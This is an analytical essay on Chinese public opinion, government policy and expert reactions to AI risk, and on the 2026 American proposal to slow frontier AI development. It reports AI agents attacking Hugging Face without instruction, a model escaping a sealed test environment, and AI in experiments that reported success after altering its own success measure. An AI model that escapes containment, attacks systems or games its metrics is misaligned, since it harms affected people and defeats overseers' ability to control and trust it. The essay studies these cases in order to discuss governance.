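Chinese respondents may say what they think the authorities want to hear. Political scientists call it preference falsification when people misstate their opinions, in public or to a pollster, because their real ones are risky. Corvino and Li admitted that they could hardly control for it. Their survey was anonymous, but the students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, and some may have wondered who else could see the IDs.

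A list experiment can estimate how much people hide. The researcher randomly splits a sample in half. People in one half read a few harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in the other half do the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. Nobody reveals which statements they agree with, but the difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive one. If the averages were 2.1 and 2.7, for example, the estimate would be 60%.

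Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but estimated support in the list experiments was between 50 and 70%. The researchers regard even this as an upper limit, because some people will be cautious however they are asked.

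Nobody seems to have run a list experiment on AI in China. AI is a much less dangerous subject than the Party's right to rule, so people probably hide less about it. But the state promotes AI as a source of national strength, so fear may lead polls to overstate the share of optimists. The state also favours regulation and talks of cooperation with Washington, as Corvino and Li point out, so polls could overstate support for those too. If the 85% who wanted regulation were inflated as much as support for the Party, the real figure would be 45 to 65%. This is an extreme assumption, since 82% also wanted AI regulated in one American poll, where fear of the police is not a likely explanation.

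The question about a pause is probably the least affected. In April 2024 there was no obvious official answer for students to copy, and their answers were spread over all the options, as one would expect from people giving their own opinion. The students also chose surveillance as the greatest risk, which suggests that they were not simply trying to please. The question did not say whose surveillance, but a frightened student could have chosen a safer answer.

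### Optimism and the last bus

In her essay, first published in the magazine Asterisk, Qian argues that a person can sincerely tell a pollster that AI is beneficial and still be afraid of it, because they believe that AI is coming whatever they do and that people who don't master it will suffer.

She traces this belief to the 1990s, when the government let much of state industry merge, shrink or collapse. By the end of 1999, over 24 million workers had lost jobs in the state sector, most of them in the northeast. In one district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. State enterprises had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare, so dismissed workers lost more than their wages. Over roughly the same years, the economy of the Pearl River Delta, in the south, grew almost eightfold. People watched neighbours and relatives become rich or destitute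 within a few years, and many concluded that those who became poor had been lazy or slow. Officials encouraged this view by describing the reforms as inevitable and telling people to seize the opportunity.

The anthropologist Xiang Biao called the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the present chance will never get another. According to Qian, learning English and learning to write software were each once the last bus. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for elementary courses in AI. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies so that engineers could install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones, despite several state warnings about its security. User numbers alone would make these people look enthusiastic, even if they were acting out of fear of being left behind.

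This matters for efforts to restrain AI because Americans who want to regulate, pause or stop it assume somebody can still steer it. Chinese workers in the 1990s had no such option, and Qian thinks they and their children learned to adapt instead. Such people might strongly dislike AI and still see no point in a campaign to slow it. The DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu reasoned this way.

Some surveys about work support her. Qian cites one in which 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs. A report by Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, and researchers at Fudan University supports her more strongly. In August 2026, 刘 (2026) wrote in *AI会不会抢走工作？* ("Will AI take our jobs?") that 62% of respondents worried about being replaced by "people who understand AI better", while fewer worried about being replaced by AI itself. People with the first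 worry will hurry to learn AI. They may also prefer that everyone slow down together, but Tencent, which sells AI, did not ask respondents about that.

ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* reports two more surveys. The Tencent Research Institute surveyed over 3,000 Chinese internet users and found that nearly 80% feared AI would devalue their professional skills. Younger respondents worried more about their occupations. In 2025 People's Daily reported that good jobs and the effects of AI were young people's second-biggest concern, after the cost of housing and living, and that 72% of its respondents shared this concern. Since the Party's own newspaper published this figure, respondents have little reason to think that worrying about jobs is forbidden.

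Other results look contradictory. In a 2026 University College London survey, under 10% of people in China worried about fewer job openings. Ipsos found in 2025 that people in China were more optimistic than people in most countries about AI's effect on the job market. People elsewhere are more pessimistic, according to *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert 2026), which summarises a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries. One reason may be that people can expect as many vacancies as before and still fear losing their own jobs to someone younger who uses AI better. Another may be the kind of work people do. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that need their physical presence, compared with 47% of American workers, and chatbots do not yet threaten most of those jobs.

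Qian's account is a historical interpretation that no pollster has tested. If she is right, people in the northeast should adopt AI as eagerly as people in the Pearl River Delta but expect less good from it, which a survey could check. She also concedes that many who did well out of the 1990s are probably sincere in their enthusiasm. High-speed trains and mobile payments improved their lives within a generation, so they have good reason to expect the same of the next technology. The available surveys can't distinguish these people from the frightened ones, since both would agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

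### How complaints reach the government

Chinese citizens cannot form an independent group to press for slower AI, but the government still learns of some of their objections. When the internet company Baidu launched a fleet of driverless taxis in Wuhan, taxi drivers saw them as a threat to their living and protested. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the American think tank New America, writes that the protests caught the attention of China's leaders. She adds that Chinese rules on technology often follow incidents at home, because the Communist Party needs to show some responsiveness to keep its authority.

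The drivers had advantages that a campaigner against superintelligence would lack. They worked in one city, they could point to the cars, and any official could understand what they stood to lose. They were also asking for protection from a single product, which Baidu could have withdrawn from Wuhan without slowing its research.

People have also sued over AI. According to Sacks, courts in various parts of China have ruled for plaintiffs who lost their jobs to it. In September the Supreme People's Court held that the makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property, in cases ranging from self-driving to price discrimination. Academics with links to the government have proposed making the companies prove that they were not at fault. Such rulings make it more expensive to replace workers or release a careless product, which may slow the use of AI somewhat. They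 don't restrict the training of more powerful models, which campaigners for pacing want to slow, and people can sue only after they have been harmed.

The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they report that posts harshly criticising leaders and policies were no more likely to be removed than other posts. The censors removed posts that might bring people together to act, even when those posts supported the government. This may help to explain why Liu's gloomy essay stayed online, since he did not invite his readers to do anything.

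In a later experiment, described in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests to 2,103 Chinese county governments in the name of a citizen in financial difficulty. About a third of the counties answered, and they did so considerably more often when the writer threatened to act with others or to complain to a higher level of government. Local officials therefore respond partly because they fear the collective action that the censors try to prevent, and they would have less reason to answer if nobody could plausibly organise.

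Both studies predate the present AI boom, and controls on Chinese society have tightened since. If the pattern still holds, the government probably hears a lot about lost jobs, fraud and unsafe products, and very little about loss of control over advanced AI. No county office handles that danger, and nobody can yet prove that it has hurt them. An accident could change this quickly. The government can be strict when the harm is specific. Its new rules on companion chatbots, which might lead users to harm themselves, are strict enough that some companies removed their products from app stores.

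A government that collects complaints privately can learn fairly well what its public thinks and act on it, but people abroad see only the resulting rule. Campaigners in London or Washington therefore cannot cite those complaints when a critic asks who in China wants AI slowed down.

### The choice that pollsters left out

People readily support regulation when nobody mentions the trade-offs. In Zeng's poll, 91% of respondents thought that every large AI model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance, while at most a third supported any pause. Neither that 91% nor the 85% of students who wanted the government to regulate AI had to say what they would give up for it.

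Polls outside China have asked people to weigh AI progress against regulation. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which two-thirds of the British public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if that slowed development. Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries, not including China, whether it mattered more to advance science and medicine through AI or to protect industries through regulation, and 58% chose advancing science and medicine. China is also missing from Stanford HAI's chart of how far people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, though Ipsos asked that question in the same 2025 survey that produced the Chinese optimism figure.

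On the present evidence, most Chinese people who answer surveys like AI, want the state to control it and do not expect it to kill them. In the only two polls that mentioned a pause, about a third supported one, and more of the students opposed it than supported it. There was therefore no hidden majority for a pause in 2023 or 2024, unless people concealed their views far more than seems likely. The public might still support restraint under an agreement that also bound the Americans. Such an agreement is the version most likely to win a majority, because the students believed that safety needs cooperation. A proposal that China slow down alone would probably do badly, as it would in most countries.

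The Trust Group wanted an institute that could poll the Soviet and American publics independently, but never got one. A modest version is already possible for AI. Corvino and Li used only two campus forums and, at 20 yuan per respondent, would have paid no more than about $2,900 in total. A new survey could ask about a verified agreement with the United States, and put the question to half the sample in a list experiment. It is harder to say whether the authorities would tolerate a national survey, particularly if the results embarrassed them.

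## Autumn 2026 and the American call to slow down AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and within two days politicians in Washington and officials in Beijing had rejected the call. The Americans said they had to stay ahead of China, while Chinese newspapers said the call was an attempt to hold China back.

Chinese readers could already read about the warnings behind the call. On 8 September the American news site Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later Guangming Online, a state news site, reposted an account of the story from the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper that belongs to People's Daily. The headline, in Cowhig's (2026) translation, called the story a "doomsday warning".

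### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down AI. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

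He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. His plan had three steps. First, each company would give evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, he described four levels of agreement with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending with a full pause.

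Until China agreed, the American lead would limit how far the democracies could slow down. Write L for that lead in months, and D for the number of months by which American companies delay reaching some dangerous level of capability. If Chinese companies keep to their present speed, the Americans stay ahead only while

D < L.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. But Qian notes that Chinese models are always months behind on general benchmarks. If the lead is under a year, American companies cannot take an extra year or two without breaking Amodei's rule unless Chinese companies also slow down, by C months, which changes the condition to D < L + C. Beijing could agree to this delay, or Washington could impose it by withholding advanced chips.

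Amodei wanted both. He supported keeping the export controls on chips and acting against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. In Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, his company had already argued that the main task was to avoid squandering the American advantage. The arithmetic is the same whether China slows down willingly or not, but chip controls give Beijing a reason to refuse an agreement. (The rule may also be a little too strict. If Chinese companies learn as much from American models as the complaints about distillation imply, a slower American frontier would slow them too.)

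### The answer from Washington

President Trump answered the next day. He compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" and said that whoever won the AI race "wins", though he also mentioned guardrails, according to Chen Qingrui (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, a Global Times article that relayed American news reports. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wanted guardrails, but said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety and that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security. On the Monday, Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026).

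Western peace campaigners had faced much the same accusation in 1982, when critics said that their marches served Moscow. END responded partly by defending the Trust Group, which showed that END did not side with the Soviet government. Amodei had no comparable group in China to defend. He supported chip controls instead, which did not protect him from the accusation and antagonised the government whose agreement his third step required. That antagonism is the clearest harm from the missing counterpart in the whole episode, although Anthropic already favoured the controls and might well have asked for them anyway.

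### The answer from Beijing

The Global Times published its editorial on 13 September, calling the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and saying its true aim was to curb China's AI development and keep China out of global AI governance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* also quotes the paper's argument that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. China Daily called the slowdown "self-serving" on the 14th. OpenAI's Altman and Elon Musk had backed Amodei, and the editorial compared the three companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The same day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody.

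Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) made the fullest version of the Chinese case four days later. It pointed out that Amodei's essay had appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by listing its shares, at a valuation of about $2 trillion. The company had also committed to buying computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that a slowdown would let Anthropic present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that audits and safety tests would hurt small companies more than the leading ones, which could afford them.

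Some Americans agreed. The Global Times quoted David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules it wants. Some critics who take the danger seriously also distrust Anthropic. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race.

The timing of the share sale is weak evidence of a commercial motive, since the attack on Hugging Face explains the date of the essay just as well. Liu's point about costs is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic can host a team of evaluators more easily than a start-up can. By December, Amodei and Altman both said their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had hurt his company competitively. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, a problem the embedded evaluators would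 address. Even if Anthropic's motives were entirely commercial, self-improving AI would be no safer.

### The safety framework of 14 September

On the day Guo complained of fearmongering, China published the 2026 version of its AI safety framework, which also included a warning about recursive self-improvement. The drafters could hardly have written the warning in reply to an essay published two days earlier, so it probably reflects what Chinese officials already thought.

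Each yearly version has described the danger more fully. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that would acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. In 2025 they added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of their principles. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website explained that the principle guarded against risks to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose". The 2026 drafters noted that AI was increasingly able to deceive people and to act in the physical world.

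Chinese officials were also regulating the near-term version of this danger. According to CNA, a May 2026 policy requires developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Work had begun on a compulsory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the first in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that break out of their test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

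None of these measures limits how fast a company may train a more powerful model. Zhong Yan (2026) set out the reasoning in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI slips out of control?"), published on 24 July on the website of Qiushi, the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee. Zhong began with the Hugging Face attack and said that something people had long feared had finally happened. Zhong cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and said more and more people thought the risk was real. But Zhong said the answer was "absolutely not" to refuse to develop or use AI, and that governments should regulate it faster while development continued. Zhong blamed the United States for paying too little attention to safety and the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hindered innovation. Zhong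 said leading companies everywhere should be prudent and install guardrails, but did not ask any of them to slow down.

A Chinese official could therefore accept most of Amodei's description of the danger and still reject his remedy. The Foreign Ministry obscured this by using the word "fearmongering", and so did an essay that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published on 13 September. Chen's essay named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's critical infrastructure. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart. Her description fits Chen's essay better than it fits the framework published the next day.

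### The incident channel

Before the quarrel began, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from a Tsinghua University centre. After they met again in Washington on 24 September, both sides said they would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, The Straits Times reported in *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Two days before the Washington summit, Trump had announced that his administration would call the technology "super intelligence". He said Xi seemed to like the name. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

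An incident channel requires much less of either side than pacing does, because nobody has to delay a model. A government that learns early of a runaway agent can also protect its own networks. But the two sides first have to agree on what counts as an incident and which incidents they must report. Gong Ke was still urging them to do this in December. By then the channel's status was unclear. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, did not appear to have met about it at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

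Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China had expected trouble with the dialogue because the two governments start from different positions. She thinks a major security incident could make Beijing stricter about releasing open-weight models. But she also thinks its conduct over COVID-19 suggests it would close itself off rather than share what had happened. If she is right, the dialogue would fail when it was most needed. The Soviet government did something similar in 1987, when it let American seismologists stay in Kazakhstan but had their instruments switched off during its own tests.

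A minor case had already occurred in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sealed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Researchers outside China disclosed the incident, and Moonshot did not answer Reuters' questions about it. If Beijing ever used the channel to report an escape that outsiders had not discovered, foreigners would learn more about Chinese intentions than they would from joint statements.

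### The Hong Kong forum

By early December the American proposal had become more specific. Amodei had published a second essay with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and Altman had written an essay of his own. Senior Chinese experts responded at an AI governance forum hosted by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that they saw no good reason for China to slow its AI industry.

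Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen, concluded that "development is paramount". He thought regulators should not hold back progress because of any single worry, but should focus on making systems trustworthy and restrict only those that could outgrow their design. Gong Ke compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and said that AI was something people had engineered, not an uncontrollable force of nature.

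Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed the Beijing red lines in 2024, moderated the discussion. He warned that developers might not know in advance that a new model would break through its limits. This is a problem for Gao's position, because a regulator who restricts only dangerous systems has to recognise them early, and if even the developers can't, the regulator will usually act too late. Xue's remark is a good argument for building such systems more slowly, though he is not reported to have drawn that conclusion. Gong's comparison also supports slowing down, because an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the authorities have certified it, however long that takes.

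The speakers still favoured working with the Americans on safety. Gao said that cooperation would speed up AI progress and that conflict would hurt both countries. Amodei saw gaining time as the main purpose of cooperation.

### Chinese proposals for limits

Before the dispute, a few people in China had publicly proposed limits stricter than anything in the official framework. The most detailed proposal appeared on 15 July, when the technology site Huxiu republished a commentary from the Economic Observer (2026), *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself"). The commentary divided AI's research on AI into five levels. Ordinary help with research would need no new rules. Systems that did most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. Complete recursive self-improvement without supervision would be banned in principle, and every experiment with complete recursive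 self-improvement would need an international assessment. No single system would be allowed to propose a change to itself, carry it out and judge the result.

The author also observed that competition gives companies little reason to slow down, and that no leading company had yet done so alone because of the risks. Amodei gave a similar diagnosis two months later. The limit on complete self-improvement is at least as strict as his, but it restricts what a system may do without people and does not set an overall speed for development.

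After Amodei's essay, Zhang Jing (2026) of the Shanghai news site The Paper interviewed Ma Xingjun, who studies AI safety at Fudan University. Ma thought that talk of doomsday was exaggerated and that AI was still essentially a tool. But he had seen the behavior that worried the Americans in his own experiments on self-improvement, where the AI sometimes reported success after changing the measure it was supposed to meet. He concluded that safety had to advance in step with capability, which is also the aim of pacing, but in the published interview he does not call for slower development. Zeng Yi had said in February that slowing down a bit was better, seven months before the phrase "pace the frontier" became associated with American executives and chip controls. A Chinese scientist who repeated Zeng's advice in October would have seemed to be siding with the Americans.

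Humanitas Ark, a private organisation in Beijing founded by Hu Jiaqi in 2018, looks more like a campaign. It wants countries to control high-risk technologies together, and says it has sent more than a million letters about humanity's future to world leaders and others. On 8 November it hosted a discussion in Beijing with Morten Meldal, a Danish Nobel laureate in chemistry. These claims come from its own press release (Humanitas Ark, 2026), in which it neither mentions pacing nor asks anything of the Chinese government.

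American campaigners did quote Chinese sources. MIRI published a new edition of its compilation of hopeful Chinese statements in October, a few weeks after the dispute. The quotations had no apparent effect on American policy. Trump and Johnson had argued that the United States must win, not that nobody in China was worried about AI, so quoting Tsinghua professors did not rebut them.

### Why Beijing refused

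The Chinese government accepts limits on particular AI products and abilities but has shown no interest in slowing AI development, so the simplest explanation, that it rejects restraint altogether, goes too far. Its regulators held back chatbots for months in 2023, and Gao would restrict systems that rewrite their own goals. But the government has been pushing AI into every industry since early 2026, and when Anthropic released Mythos, which finds security flaws automatically, it urged Chinese companies to match it. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees in July that the company would spend two years on a "Touch High Project" to build AI that can improve itself.

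Others think Beijing mainly objects to American terms. Schaefer says Beijing takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the Global Times that governance must not become a tool for locking in an existing lead, and one part of Amodei's plan can fairly be described that way. China Daily's sarcastic editorial still urged cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone". But if the terms were the only obstacle, China would probably have proposed a slowdown on its own terms. Its officials have instead suggested a larger role for the United Nations, open models and more dialogue.

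Chinese engineers gave the Wall Street Journal a third explanation. They thought they trailed American companies by months or more, and some saw an existential threat as a distant, first-world problem. Qian told the Journal that people in American companies may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) adds that Chinese companies have limited computing power and so expect AI self-improvement to take off much later than Americans do. He asks why China would agree to slow down if it sees no crisis coming.

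This last explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for both the framework and the refusal. People can write sincerely about a danger and put off acting on it while they think it is years away. American terms probably explain the angry tone of the replies better than their substance. Believing the danger is distant is also convenient for a country trying to catch up, so the belief may outlast the evidence for it. Z.AI said in August that it had matched Mythos. If that is true, it can no longer claim to be too far behind to worry. Tang did promise to spend billions of dollars on safety alongside the work on self-improvement.

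The New Indian Express connects this to a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four variables: the gap between the countries, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In some conditions both countries pause, and in others both race. Sometimes both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In the case the researchers call Subversion, the country that is ahead pauses and the other speeds up to overtake it.

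The newspaper's columnist thinks Amodei assumes Subversion and tries to prevent it by cutting off the laggard's chips. According to the column, the researchers found that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would hurt it more, not when its chip supply falls. That result seems too strong as a guide to policy, since a laggard with no hope of overtaking has less reason to rush. But it does suggest that Amodei neglected an easy step, sharing incident data with Beijing, which he gave one sentence after giving chips three paragraphs. A detailed account of the July attack might do more to convince Chinese engineers that the danger is close.

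A limit on the speed of AI development would also be hard to verify. Amodei took the Soviet-American talks that capped missiles as his model, but satellites could count missiles. They cannot show whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the companies could find out, but China has not proposed letting independent monitors into its AI companies.

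### Qian and the question of how far ahead is enough

Qian doubts that better information about China would settle the American argument. Chinese models have repeatedly trailed in evaluations over the past year, yet Americans keep saying that China is catching up or about to win. She examines the advantages people cite for China and finds most of them irrelevant to the most advanced models.

Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as the top American ones. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. China's supposed wealth of data matters less than it once did. One estimate is that pre-training, the stage that uses raw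 text from the internet, took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing in early 2024 and is projected to take 7% by late 2026. Chinese text also makes up only about 1.1% of the web.

She concludes that the "but China" worry is mainly psychological. People anxious about losing a race believe whatever evidence confirms their fear, and the demand to get further ahead before regulating can then block regulation permanently. Her evidence is about Chinese capabilities, but the argument also applies to Chinese intentions. If a year of test results has not reassured people in Washington, a petition by Chinese engineers probably would not either. People in Washington could call the petitioners powerless, or suspect that the Chinese government had arranged the petition.

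Some of the fear is more reasonable than Chan allows. She considers the best Chinese models nearly as powerful as the American ones, but benchmarks can miss important differences. If AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, a few months' lead might grow quickly, and whoever was slightly behind could lose for good. But on that view the next few months are always decisive, so it is never safe to give up any of the lead. Amodei's essay has the same problem. He wants to use up the lead on safety and also to keep it "as large as possible", and he never says how many months' lead would be enough to start using it.
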